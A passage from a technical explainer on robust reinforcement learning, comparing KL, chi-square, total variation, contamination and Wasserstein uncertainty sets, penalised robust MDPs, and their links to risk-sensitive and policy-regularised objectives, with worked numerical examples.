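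Decision-makers who trust their model but want bad outcomes to be rare can limit the probability of failure with a standard safe approximation, the Bernstein approximation. Hu and Hong use this correspondence to show that doing so is mathematically the same as guarding against every model in a KL ball whose radius δ is the logarithm of one over the permitted probability. A 5% limit corresponds to a radius of about 3.0, and a radius of 0.5 to a limit of about 61%.

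The robust value stops falling once δ reaches log(1/κ), where κ is again the nominal probability of the worst next state, or the total if several states tie for worst. A distribution that is certain to lead to the worst next state has a KL divergence of log(1/κ) from P0, so at this radius the ball contains it and the adversary cannot lower the value further. For action A, κ is 0.1 and the threshold is log 10, or about 2.30.

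The dual gives the same answer. The slope of the dual function at λ = 0 is log(1/κ) − δ. The function is concave, so if this slope is zero or negative, the function cannot rise from there and the best λ is 0. Hu and Hong proved that λ = 0 is optimal exactly when the worst value is finite, κ is positive and δ is at least log(1/κ). If the value has a continuous distribution under P0, κ is zero and the best λ is positive at every radius.

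The threshold differs by state and action and is lowest where the bad outcome is already likely. For action C, whose bad outcome has probability 0.9, it is about 0.105. At a radius of 0.2, C's worst-case value would therefore equal the value of its bad outcome, while A's would be about 6.7.

Wang and colleagues give a radius beyond which this happens everywhere. Let p_min be the smallest positive transition probability anywhere in the nominal model. Once δ is at least log(1/p_min), the robust Bellman equation becomes

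Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min { V(s') : P0(s'|s,a) > 0 }

The operator then computes the value for the worst path that the nominal model allows, and the nominal probabilities matter only through which ones are zero. With a radius of log 1000, or about 6.9, the machine is worth 1 because the adversary breaks it after one step. At that radius, it would still be worth 1 if its nominal breakdown probability were 0.5.

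## What changes with a different divergence?

The derivation of the KL dual used the facts that the average value is linear in P and that the divergence is a sum of convex terms, one for each next state. Both hold for every f-divergence, so the same steps give a dual for each one.

### One dual for every f-divergence

Write t(s') for the ratio P(s')/P0(s'). The Lagrangian becomes an average under P0:

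L = η − λδ + Σ P0(s') [ t(s')( V(s') − η ) + λ f(t(s')) ]

Each ratio appears in only one term, so the adversary can choose them separately. The result depends on the convex conjugate of f,

f*(u) = sup over t ≥ 0 of { ut − f(t) }

which is the greatest height of the line with slope u above the graph of f. The lowest value of the bracket is −λ f*((η − V(s'))/λ), and the dual is therefore

inf { Σ P(s') V(s') : D(P‖P0) ≤ δ } = sup over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η − λδ − λ E_P0[ f*( (η − V)/λ ) ] }

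Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, put this expression into the robust Bellman operator. The search has two variables however many states there are. Only f* changes from one divergence to another:

- For KL, f*(u) = exp(u − 1).
- For chi-square, f*(u) = (1 + u/2)² − 1 when u is at least −2, and −1 otherwise.
- For total variation, f*(u) = u when u lies between −½ and ½. Below −½ it stays at −½, and above ½ it is infinite.

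For KL, the best η for a given λ is λ(1 − log Z(λ)). Substituting it gives −λ log Z(λ) − λδ, the one-variable formula derived above. For total variation and chi-square, it is easier to eliminate λ and keep a version of η.

In *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, Tang, Liu and Xu (2025) recommend a separate algorithm for each divergence because the general dual can cause numerical problems. Some conjugates have kinks or flat stretches that make the best η hard to find accurately.

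### Total variation

The total variation conjugate is infinite above ½, so η cannot exceed V(s') + λ/2 for any state s'. This includes states that P0 rules out, because the total variation ball contains distributions that reach them. Let V_min be the lowest value of any state in the model. The dual becomes

sup { E_P0[ min(V, η + λ/2) ] − λδ }, subject to η + λ/2 ≤ V_min + λ

The quantity η + λ/2 acts as a cap on the value function. For a given cap, the smallest λ is best, and the constraint allows nothing smaller than the cap minus V_min. If we now use η for the cap itself, one variable remains:

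inf { Σ P(s') V(s') : TV(P, P0) ≤ δ } = max over η of { E_P0[ min(V, η) ] − δ(η − V_min) }

Shi and colleagues use this form in value iteration and search for η between the lowest and highest values in the current table.

Under total variation, moving a given amount of probability counts the same between any two states, so the adversary takes an amount δ from the best next states and moves it all to the worst state in the model. The optimal cap η is the next-state value at which the adversary stops taking probability. Raising η slightly increases the first term of the dual in proportion to the nominal probability of next states worth more than η, and increases the subtracted term in proportion to δ. The two increases balance when that probability equals δ.

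In the two-action example with δ = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of action A's probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, so A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.0. Action B leads to its state with certainty under P0, but the adversary can still move 0.1 of its probability to the state worth 0. B is then worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and A is now the better action. If the adversary could use only next states that P0 allows, B would keep its value of 8 and the two actions would tie.

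The probability that the adversary moves adds the same amount, δV_min, to every action's worst case. Actions with equal immediate rewards are therefore ranked by what remains of their nominal averages after the adversary removes the δ of probability on the highest-value next states.

Papers differ on whether to include the factor of ½ in total variation. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) defines it with f(t) = |t − 1|, so a radius of 0.2 in that paper describes the same ball as 0.1 here.

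### Chi-square

The chi-square ball has a more direct derivation than the general dual. Let m and σ² be the mean and variance of the next-state value under P0. Moving from P0 to P changes the average value by

Σ P0(s') ( t(s') − 1 )( V(s') − m )

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum is at most the square root of the chi-square divergence times σ². The worst case is therefore at least m − √(δσ²), and the adversary reaches that bound by setting

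t(s') = 1 − √(δ/σ²) ( V(s') − m )

KL tilts the nominal probabilities exponentially, while chi-square tilts them linearly. A linear tilt eventually falls below zero, so for large δ the chi-square formula can assign invalid negative probabilities to the best next states.

The remedy is to cap the values, as with total variation. Capping never raises a value, so for every cap η the bound for the capped values is also a lower bound for V itself. The highest of these bounds is exact:

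inf { Σ P(s') V(s') : χ²(P‖P0) ≤ δ } = max over η of { E_P0[ min(V, η) ] − √( δ Var_P0[ min(V, η) ] ) }

At the best cap η, the worst-case distribution puts no probability on next states with values above η, and its tilt is linear in the capped values, so the Cauchy-Schwarz bound holds with equality.

For action A with δ = 0.2, the mean is 9 and the variance is 9. The worst-case mean is 9 − √1.8, or about 7.66, and the probability of the good outcome falls from 0.9 to about 0.766. B keeps its value of 8, as it did under KL, so it is the better action.

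Reducing a next state's nominal probability p to zero requires a chi-square divergence of at least p/(1 − p). If δ is below this threshold for the least likely next state, the formula without a cap is exact for every value function. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same threshold in a condition that guarantees a solution to the robust Bellman equation for long-run average reward. The threshold is 9 for A's good outcome and about 0.11 for the earlier action C, which reaches the state worth 10 with probability 0.1. At δ = 0.2, the formula without a cap gives C a value of −0.34, while the capped version correctly gives 0.

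Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, give a different-looking formula for the same worst case:

max over η of { η − √( (1 + δ) E_P0[ (max(η − V, 0))² ] ) }

This is the general dual with λ eliminated. The two formulas have the same maximum but can reach it at different values of η. For action A, the formula in Huang and colleagues peaks at η ≈ 15.7, above the value of any state, so a search over η has to extend well beyond the range of V. The capped-variance formula reaches the maximum at η = 10.

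### Contamination sets

A contamination set contains every mixture of the nominal distribution with an arbitrary one:

U(s,a) = { (1 − β) P0(·|s,a) + βq : q any distribution over states }

The literature usually writes R for β and calls this the R-contamination model. It comes from robust statistics, and Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, used it to build a learning algorithm. The adversary controls only q and does best to put all of it on the worst state. No dual is necessary, and the operator is

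(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(1 − β) E_P0[V] + γβ V_min

This is an ordinary Bellman operator with a discount factor of γ(1 − β), plus a term that is the same for every state and action. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change which policy is best in an infinite-horizon problem, so guarding against contamination gives the same policy as solving the nominal problem with this smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, the discount factor falls to 0.9801 and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50. With β = 0.1, the horizon is about 9 steps.

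Contamination changes decisions only by making distant rewards count for less, so it cannot reverse a choice like the one between A and B, where all the value comes at the next step. With β = 0.1, both nominal values are multiplied by 0.9, so A is worth 8.1 and B is worth 7.2.

The extra term vanishes in models with a fail state whose value is always 0. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) studies this case for problems in which the policy must also meet a constraint on a second reward. In these problems, the smaller discount factor belongs only in the robust calculation. The constraint's threshold and any tests in a changed environment should keep the original γ.

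Every distribution in the contamination set lies within total variation distance β of P0, because only a share β of the probability can move. The total variation ball is therefore the larger set, and its worst-case value is never higher. In the example, it gives A 8.0, while contamination gives 8.1. The total variation adversary takes probability from the best outcomes only, while the contamination adversary has to take it from all outcomes in proportion to their probability. Wang and Zou point out that the ball contains the contamination set but wrongly conclude that total variation is the less conservative choice.

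The attraction of contamination is that learning from samples is easy. The operator is linear in P0, so after observing one next state s', the agent can use

(1 − β) V(s') + β V_min

as an estimate of the worst case that is right on average. Wang and Zou's algorithm does this within Q-learning, which updates one table entry after each observed step. (They minimise costs, so their formula has the highest cost in place of V_min.) The algorithm needs no more memory than ordinary Q-learning, whereas a method that estimates the model has to store a probability for every combination of state, action and next state.

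The same shortcut fails for KL and chi-square. With a single observation, the estimated distribution puts all its probability on s'. A KL or chi-square ball around that estimate contains no other distribution, so the update reduces to the ordinary one. A total variation ball around the same estimate gives the contamination formula, with δ in place of β.

*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) changes the uncertainty set so that the adversary can choose only neighbouring states, instead of the worst state anywhere. The operator is still a contraction, and the result is less extreme when the process could not plausibly reach the worst state in one step.

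### Wasserstein balls

Choosing neighbours requires a notion of which states are close together, which f-divergences lack. If a robot's model predicts that it will stop at a certain point, an f-divergence treats stopping a centimetre away and stopping a kilometre away as equally different from the prediction. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) makes this objection and uses the Wasserstein distance instead.

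The Wasserstein distance is built from a distance d(x,y) between states. Moving an amount m of probability from x to y adds m·d(x,y) to a total, and the distance between two distributions is the smallest total that turns one into the other. The adversary can choose any distribution within Wasserstein distance δ of P0, so it can move a lot of probability a short way or a little probability a long way, including to states with zero probability under P0.

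The dual follows from charging λ for each unit of transport. The probability at each nominal next state s' then goes wherever the value plus the transport charge is lowest:

inf { Σ P(s') V(s') : W(P, P0) ≤ δ } = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_P0[ min over y of ( V(y) + λ d(s',y) ) ] − λδ }

There is no η because transport keeps the total probability at 1. If any two different states are one unit apart, the inner minimum is min(V(s'), V_min + λ). Treating V_min + λ as the cap gives back the total variation formula.

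Because the dual takes a minimum over y, an adversary that changes the transition probabilities can also be viewed as one that lets the nominal transition happen and then moves the agent to a worse state nearby. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) uses this duality to connect robustness to changed dynamics with robustness to disturbed states. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) also uses it to write the robust Bellman operator without a search over distributions.

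The distances between states can determine whether A or B is better. Let δ = 0.2, and suppose the state worth 0 is the bottom of a cliff and the three states lie on a line, with A's good state 1 metre from the cliff and B's state 4 metres from it. The adversary can move 0.2 of A's probability to the bottom, which lowers A from 9 to 7.0, but only 0.05 of B's, which lowers B from 8 to 7.6, so B is better. If A's good state and B's state swap places, A falls only to 8.5 and B falls to 6.4, so A is better.

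Using this extra information requires someone to supply the distances between states. A robot's state may combine positions in metres with speeds in metres per second, and their relative weights affect which disturbances the ball contains.

### The same decision under each set

| Uncertainty set | Size | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | 0.1 | 7.43 | 8 | B |
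| Chi-square ball | 0.2 | 7.66 | 8 | B |
| Total variation ball | 0.1 | 8.0 | 7.2 | A |
| Contamination | 0.1 | 8.1 | 7.2 | A |
| Wasserstein, cliff near A's good state | 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 | B |
| Wasserstein, cliff near B's state | 0.2 | 8.5 | 6.4 | A |

Huang and colleagues caution that equal radii need not describe comparable perturbations, so part of the disagreement could come from the radii in the table. To remove that effect, we can set the total variation radius to about 0.157, which gives A the same worst case as the KL ball does. B then falls to about 6.74, so A still wins. The disagreement comes from the shape of the set, because the total variation ball changes B's certain outcome at any radius, while the KL ball never does. A loses its lead at a radius of about 0.044 for KL, about 0.11 for chi-square, and 0.5 for total variation.

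The breakable machine shows the same effect over a long horizon. With a KL ball of radius 0.01, the machine was worth about 55, so the owner traded it for the safe income worth 60. Chi-square is about twice KL for small changes, so a chi-square radius of 0.02 is roughly equivalent there, but the two measures differ considerably for rare events such as breakdowns. The worst breakdown probability is about 0.0055 under chi-square, compared with 0.0082 under KL. The machine is therefore worth about 65 with the chi-square ball, and the owner should keep it.

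Under a total variation ball of radius 0.01, the machine is worth only about 48, but the owner should still keep it because the safe income is now worth even less. The adversary can send the safe income to the worthless broken state with probability 0.01 at each step, which cuts the income's value from 60 to about 30.

Unmatched radii also make experiments hard to interpret. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) tested several uncertainty sets on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice to a goal while avoiding hazards. The agent planned with a slip probability of 0.3 and then played with one of 0.1. The ordinary planner reached the goal in 15% of games, the total variation version in 18%, the chi-square version in 55% and the Wasserstein version in 58%.

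All three robust planners used a radius of 0.5. For total variation, this lets the adversary move half of the probability to the worst state at every step, so that planner's low score may reflect an oversized ball more than a poor choice of divergence. The ordinary planner also did badly when the slip probability was 0.3 in both planning and play, scoring 10% against chi-square's 35%. It was supposed to optimise for this case, so it had probably not found the best policy with the simulations it had.

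### What each dual costs to compute

Dam and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that a robust update over n possible next states takes at most on the order of n log n operations for all the balls they consider, compared with n for an ordinary update.

For total variation, the extra work is sorting the states by value. The adversary's strategy then takes a single pass, removing probability from the highest-value states until it has removed δ. The order depends only on V, so one sort per round of value iteration serves every state and action. Chi-square can use the same sorted list, because running totals of the probabilities, values and squared values give the mean and variance at any cap without another pass. KL needs the bisection over λ instead of a sort. Contamination needs the least computation, with one ordinary average and one lookup of V_min.

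The n log n figure is too low for a Wasserstein ball with an arbitrary distance between states. If every state is a possible next state, each of the distances could affect the answer, and reading them all takes on the order of n² operations. The computation takes fewer operations if each action has only a few possible next states, or if the distance has a simple structure, as when the states lie on a line.

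With continuous states, the next-state values can't be listed and sorted. Huang and colleagues estimate the averages by sampling next states from a learned model, which is enough to compute the KL and chi-square duals. The total variation dual also needs the lowest value over the whole state space, and the Wasserstein dual needs a separate search of the state space for each sampled next state and each λ tried.

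## What happens when the ball is replaced by a penalty?

With a KL ball, the radius is the same everywhere, but the best λ differs from one state, action and round of value iteration to the next. The alternative is to drop the radius and keep a single λ throughout. The adversary may then choose any next-state distribution but pays λ for each unit of divergence from P0:

(T_λ Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ inf over all P of { Σ P(s') V(s') + λ D(P‖P0(·|s,a)) }

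In the penalised operator, lowering λ makes the adversary stronger, as raising δ does for a ball. When λ is very large, the penalty discourages any deviation and the operator approaches the ordinary Bellman operator.

This model has several names. Yang and colleagues call it a penalised robust MDP, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, call it a soft robust MDP, and Tang and colleagues call it a robust regularised MDP. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, use "robust φ-regularised", where φ is the function written f here. "Regularised" refers to a penalty on the transitions, not on the agent's choice of actions.

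Yang and colleagues adopted the penalty so that they could learn from samples by stochastic gradient steps. In the dual of the ball, λ is one of the variables, and the gradients grow without limit as λ approaches zero, so the usual convergence proofs fail. The penalty avoids this by fixing λ at a positive number.

### A worst case without a search

For KL, the identity that proved strong duality also solves the penalised problem. Its left-hand side is what the adversary now minimises, and the lowest value, −λ log Z(λ), is reached at the tilted distribution P_λ. Therefore

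inf over P of { Σ P(s') V(s') + λ KL(P‖P0) } = −λ log E_P0[exp(−V/λ)]

Each update now takes one pass over the next states instead of the seventeen or so that bisection needs. Action A leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. With λ = 8.81, its value is 8.31, which is the average value under the tilted distribution, 7.43, plus a penalty of 0.88.

Total variation also has a closed form. Moving probability from a next state s' to the worst state costs the adversary λ per unit and lowers the average by V(s') − V_min per unit. The adversary moves all of it if the reduction exceeds the cost and none of it otherwise. As Tang and colleagues show, the penalised value is

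E_P0[ min(V, V_min + λ) ]

If λ is at least the gap between the highest and lowest values, the cap has no effect and the operator is the ordinary Bellman operator.

The chi-square penalty still needs a search:

max over η of { E_P0[ min(V, η) ] − Var_P0[ min(V, η) ] / (4λ) }

The cap η is unnecessary when λ is at least half the gap between the highest next-state value and the mean. The worst case is then the mean minus 1/(4λ) times the variance.

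The penalised operator is a contraction for the same reason as the ball's. When two value functions face the same P, the charges cancel and only the difference between their averages remains. Yang and colleagues prove that the fixed point is the highest penalised value that any policy can achieve, where a policy's penalised value is

inf over P of E[ Σ γ^t ( r + γλ D ) ]

and D is the divergence at step t. Because the charges count towards this total, it isn't the expected reward under the adversary's model. It does give a guarantee, however. Whatever the true transitions are, the policy earns on average at least its penalised value minus the expected discounted total of the charges for those transitions.

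For action A with λ = 8.81, the guarantee is 8.31 − 8.81 × KL, where KL is the divergence of the true probabilities from the nominal ones. That is 8.22 at a divergence of 0.01 and 7.43 at 0.1. The ball of radius 0.1 guarantees 7.43 everywhere inside it and nothing outside, whereas the penalty's guarantee weakens gradually as the divergence grows. Zhang and colleagues recommend the penalty when nobody has specified an uncertainty set. Like a KL ball, a KL penalty gives no protection against events that have zero probability under P0.

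### The same formula as an attitude to risk

The expression −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] is much older than robust reinforcement learning. With its sign reversed, it is the entropic risk measure, which measures how undesirable an uncertain payoff is to someone who dislikes variation. A decision-maker who uses it this way trusts P0 completely. The risk-averse and robust readings agree because of a general theorem about risk measures.

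A convex risk measure σ assigns a number to each uncertain payoff V and satisfies three conditions. A payoff that is at least as high in every outcome is no riskier. Adding a certain amount m lowers the risk by m. And a mixture of two payoffs is no riskier than the corresponding average of their risks. According to the dual representation theorem, which Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work, σ is a convex risk measure exactly when there is a penalty function D such that

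σ(V) = sup over P of { −Σ P(s') V(s') − D(P) }

Half of the theorem is easy to check. For each fixed P, the expression in braces satisfies all three conditions, and taking the highest of many such expressions preserves them. The other half comes from convex duality, which also recovers the penalty from the risk measure:

D(P) = sup over V of { −σ(V) − Σ P(s') V(s') }

For the entropic risk measure, the result is D(P) = λ KL(P‖P0). A ball corresponds to a penalty of zero inside and infinity outside.

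*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) applies this correspondence to decisions over several steps. Its risk-sensitive agent faces a known model and minimises E[exp(C/λ)], where C is the total undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by λ turns this objective into the entropic risk of C without changing which policy is best. The entropic risk of C equals the entropic risk of its conditional entropic risk after the first step. The calculation can therefore run backwards one step at a time, and at each step the closed form above introduces an adversary who is penalised for KL divergence.

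This agent's best policy is thus also best for a robust agent whose adversary incurs a penalty of λ per unit of KL divergence at every step. (Osogami's printed formula multiplies the divergence by the risk parameter, which is 1/λ here, but it should divide by it.) For uncertainty sets, he also proved that if the adversary may raise any nominal probability by a factor of at most 1/α, the robust agent acts like a risk-sensitive one that considers the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes at each step.

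Discounting complicates the correspondence. An agent with this exponential objective over its total discounted reward sees a payoff t steps ahead shrunk by γ^t, which has the same effect on its caution as replacing λ with λ/γ^t. With γ = 0.99, the λ it applies 100 steps ahead is about 2.7 times the one it applies now, so it cares less and less about distant risks. The penalised operator uses the same λ at every step and corresponds to a different kind of agent, for whom Zhang and colleagues define the value one step at a time:

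V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − γ σ(P0(·|s,a), V) ]

Here σ(P0, V) is the risk of the next state's value under P0. If D is the penalty that corresponds to σ, this recursion matches the penalised one. The two problems therefore have the same optimal policies, and the same values for every policy that depends only on the current state. Earlier results of this kind for general risk measures needed an uncertainty set that changed with the policy. Zhang and colleagues avoid that by applying the risk measure only to the transitions, so the agent's own random choice of action doesn't count as a risk.

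An observer therefore can't tell from an agent's choices whether it distrusts its model or merely dislikes variation. Economists still separate the two motives. QuantEcon's lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, following a classification by Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, distinguishes risk-sensitive preferences from "multiplier preferences", which penalize departures from a reference model. Only multiplier preferences express an aversion to not knowing the probabilities.

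Hansen and Sargent had brought this idea into economics from control theory. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006) describe a decision-maker who fears that the data come from a perturbed version of an approximating model, and they limit the perturbation's relative entropy (KL divergence). They connect several two-player games of this kind to one another, to the economists' max-min theory of choice, and to the recursive form of risk sensitivity.

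### Are the ball and the penalty equivalent?

Panaganti and colleagues call the penalised problem an "equivalent alternative form" of the problem with a ball. Tang and colleagues also say the two have equivalent robust values when λ is chosen properly. Both papers rely on Theorem 3.1 of Yang and colleagues, which compares the highest value obtainable in each problem from a fixed distribution over starting states. For every radius there is a λ that makes the two values equal, and for every λ there is such a radius.

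The proof uses the intermediate value theorem. It assumes that P0 gives positive probability to every next state. As the radius grows from zero, the best value with a ball falls continuously from the ordinary optimal value to the value for the worst possible path. As λ falls from infinity to zero, the best penalised value falls continuously between the same two endpoints. Every number that one of them passes through, the other passes through too. (The theorem requires a positive λ, but large balls need λ = 0. At any radius above 2.30, the KL ball makes action A worth 0, and its penalised value is above 0 for every positive λ.)

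The theorem therefore matches the two problems' values from a single start. It does not show that they share a best policy, worst-case transitions or values from any other start.

Replacing the ball with a penalty can change the agent's choice between A and B, where B leads with certainty to a state worth 8. With a KL ball of radius 0.1, A is worth 7.43 and the agent picks B. The dual's optimal λ for A is 8.81, but with a fixed penalty of 8.81, A is worth 8.31 and the agent picks A. The adversary chooses the same distribution for A in both cases, but the penalised value also includes the penalty term, 8.81 × 0.1 = 0.88. B is worth 8 in both cases, because under KL the adversary does not change a certain outcome. The agent switches to B only when λ falls below about 6.63.

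Under the penalty, A is worth 7.43 when λ is about 4.8. The adversary then raises the probability of the bad outcome to about 0.47, compared with 0.257 under the ball. Matching the ball's value therefore requires a different λ from matching its worst-case distribution.

The gap also appears over a long horizon. With a KL ball of radius 0.01, the breakable machine is worth about 55, so the owner trades it for the safe income worth 60. The dual's λ settles at about 26. With a fixed penalty of 26, the machine is worth about 68, so the owner keeps it. With a penalty, trading is better only when λ is below about 19.

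In both of these examples, a lower λ restores the ball's decision. In others, no radius gives the same policy as the penalty. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face the choice between A and B or a copy of it with all values divided by 10, so that the risky action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the safe one always pays 0.8. Dividing the values by 10 also divides every worst case in the ball by 10, so the KL ball leads to the same decision in both choices at every radius. The agent takes the risky action at radii below about 0.044 and the safe one above.

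Under the penalty, the agent treats the two choices differently. It switches to the safe action when λ falls below about 0.66 in the small choice and about 6.63, ten times as high, in the large one. Between these thresholds, it plays safe when the stakes are large and takes the risk when they are small. At λ = 5, this policy has a penalised value of about 4.45. Theorem 3.1 implies that some ball has the same best value. The ball of radius 0.038 does, but its best policy takes the risk both times.

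Which behaviour is preferable depends on the application. It seems sensible for an agent to be more careful when the stakes are larger, but λ is then measured in units of reward. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 may change the policy unless λ is also multiplied by 10, whereas the radius of a ball needs no adjustment.

Convex duality connects the penalty exactly to one kind of limit, a single limit on discounted relative entropy for the whole process. Hansen and Sargent's slides, *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), define the constrained problem this way. This limit needs only one multiplier, so a policy that is best from a given start under the limit is also best from that start under a penalty with some λ, although the reverse can fail. But a shared limit isn't rectangular, whereas the divergence balls in the robust Bellman operator have a separate limit, and so a separate multiplier,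 for each state and action.

### Penalties on shared factors

With very many states, an adversary who can change every next-state distribution freely may choose transitions that could never occur. Tang and colleagues address this by combining the penalty with the factor structure described earlier, in which each nominal next-state distribution is a mixture of d factors μ_i with known weights φ_i(s,a). The adversary may replace each factor μ_i with any other distribution ν_i, and the charge in a given state and action is

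λ Σ_i φ_i(s,a) D(ν_i‖μ_i)

The average next-state value and the charge are now both weighted sums with the same weights. The worst case therefore splits into one problem per factor:

w_i = inf over ν of { Σ ν(s') V(s') + λ D(ν‖μ_i) }

If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features φ_i, with coefficients θ_i, the robust value of an action is Σ_i φ_i(s,a)(θ_i + γ w_i). Tang and colleagues use a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, so their γ is 1. With a KL penalty, each w_i has the closed form −λ log E_{μ_i}[exp(−V/λ)].

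Because f-divergences are convex, the factored penalty is never lower than the penalty on the mixture, so the robust value is never lower either. The difference in value can be large. Suppose an action puts weight ½ on a factor that always leads to a state worth 10 and ½ on a factor that always leads to a state worth 0. With λ = 5, an ordinary KL penalty lowers the action's value from 5 to about 2.8. The factored penalty leaves it at 5, because each factor's next state is certain and the adversary can't change the weights. The reduced pessimism is therefore safe only if the weights are right.

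Tang and colleagues' algorithm, Robust Regularized Pessimistic Value Iteration (R2PVI), learns from a fixed set of recorded runs in the nominal environment. It starts at the last step and works backwards:

1. At each step, it estimates the w_i by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients. For total variation, it regresses the capped value of the observed next state on the weights φ. For KL, it regresses exp(−V/λ) and then takes −λ times the logarithm, after raising any estimate that is too small to be possible. For chi-square, it regresses the capped value and its square, and searches over the cap separately for each factor.
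2. It subtracts an amount that is larger for states and actions with little data.
3. It picks the action with the highest resulting value.

The subtraction in the second step guards against having too few recorded runs, while λ guards against changes in the environment.

Tang and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, provided that the data cover the states the best policy would visit under any transitions the adversary might use. A penalty has no uncertainty set to define these transitions, but the adversary never changes a factor by a divergence greater than the highest value divided by λ, because the penalty would then exceed any possible reduction in value. For KL, the bound is multiplied by e^(H/λ), which becomes very large when λ is small compared with the horizon H. A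 lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on how well the data cover the states the best policy would visit under those transitions.

The first experiment with R2PVI used a small artificial problem with five states, 16 actions and three steps, in which the agent either reaches a goal or fails. The algorithms learned from 100 runs with random actions and then acted in environments with changed transition probabilities. The experiment compared R2PVI with PEVI, a pessimistic method that assumes the transitions won't change. R2PVI did worse than PEVI when the change was small and better when it was large. Lower values of λ gave more robust policies.

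Tang and colleagues then fixed one test environment and compared R2PVI at various values of λ with DRPVI, a method that uses total variation balls, at various radii. The two methods' average rewards covered about the same range. Tang and colleagues conclude that the penalty gives equivalent policies when λ is chosen well, but similar average rewards in one environment don't show that the policies are the same.

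The second experiment used an American put option, the right to sell an asset for 100 at any time within 20 steps. The price rises or falls by 2% at each step, with equal probability in the nominal environment, and the agent decides whether to sell or wait. This problem lacks the factor structure, so Tang and colleagues designed approximate features by hand. With suitable settings, R2PVI matched DRPVI in the changed environments.

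R2PVI was also faster than both DRPVI and DRVI-L, a method for KL balls, and took about as long as PEVI, which isn't robust. The ball methods run a numerical search for every feature at every step, so their computing time grows with the number of features and the length of the horizon. For total variation and KL, R2PVI uses closed forms instead of these searches, but for chi-square it still runs a search for every feature.

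## Does regularising the policy give the same protection?

Many reinforcement learning methods put a penalty or a bonus on the agent's own choice of actions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, for example, gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. Such a term protects exactly against changes in rewards but only loosely, if at all, against changes in transitions, even though the mathematics is almost the same as for a KL penalty on transitions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular maximum-entropy algorithm, nevertheless has a reputation for producing policies that keep working when the environment changes.

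### A soft maximum over actions

Suppose the agent has a reference policy μ, such as its policy from the previous round or a uniformly random choice, and pays τ for each unit of KL divergence from it. In each state, it chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ KL(π‖μ)

where the state is left out to keep the notation short. This is the adversary's penalised problem turned upside down, and a similar identity solves it. Let Z = E_μ[exp(Q/τ)], and let π_τ(a) = μ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)/Z, which tilts the reference policy towards high-valued actions. Then for every policy π,

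Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ KL(π‖μ) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π_τ)

The last term is zero when π = π_τ and lowers the total otherwise, so the maximum is τ log E_μ[exp(Q/τ)]. When τ is close to zero, this is close to the highest Q-value among the actions that μ allows. When τ is very large, it is close to the average Q-value under μ. Researchers therefore call it a soft maximum, and the policy-regularised Bellman operator uses it in place of the ordinary one:

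(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P0(s'|s,a) · τ log E_μ[exp(Q(s',·)/τ)]

Maximum-entropy methods replace the KL penalty with a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a). Entropy is 0 for a deterministic policy and log k for a uniform choice among k actions. Entropy equals log k minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy, so if every state has the same k actions, the bonus leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

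The soft minimum over next states, −λ log E_P0[exp(−V/λ)], has the same form as the soft maximum over actions with the signs reversed, but it applies to outcomes the agent doesn't control. In the two-action example, A has a nominal value of 9 and B a value of 8. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, the soft maximum is about 8.62 and the agent picks A about 73% of the time. It would do the same if A always led to a state worth 9, because the operator uses only A's nominal average. But A has a 0.1 chance of leading to a state worth 0, and the soft minimum with λ = 1 therefore gives it a value of about 2.3. With this reference, no value of τ makes the policy-regularised agent choose B more often than A.

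One operator can contain both terms because they act in different places. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Mai and Jaillet, 2021) takes the soft maximum of worst-case action values. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) adds a KL term on the policy to a penalty on shared transition factors.

### Protection against changed rewards

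Now keep the transitions at P0 and let an adversary change the rewards. In each state, it adds ρ(a) to the reward for action a, choosing ρ from a set R. The lowest expected reward of a policy π is then

Σ π(a) r(a) − max over ρ in R of { −Σ π(a) ρ(a) }

The maximum, called the support function of R, depends only on R and π. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that an MDP with uncertain rewards is the same problem as an MDP with known rewards and this support function as the penalty on the policy.

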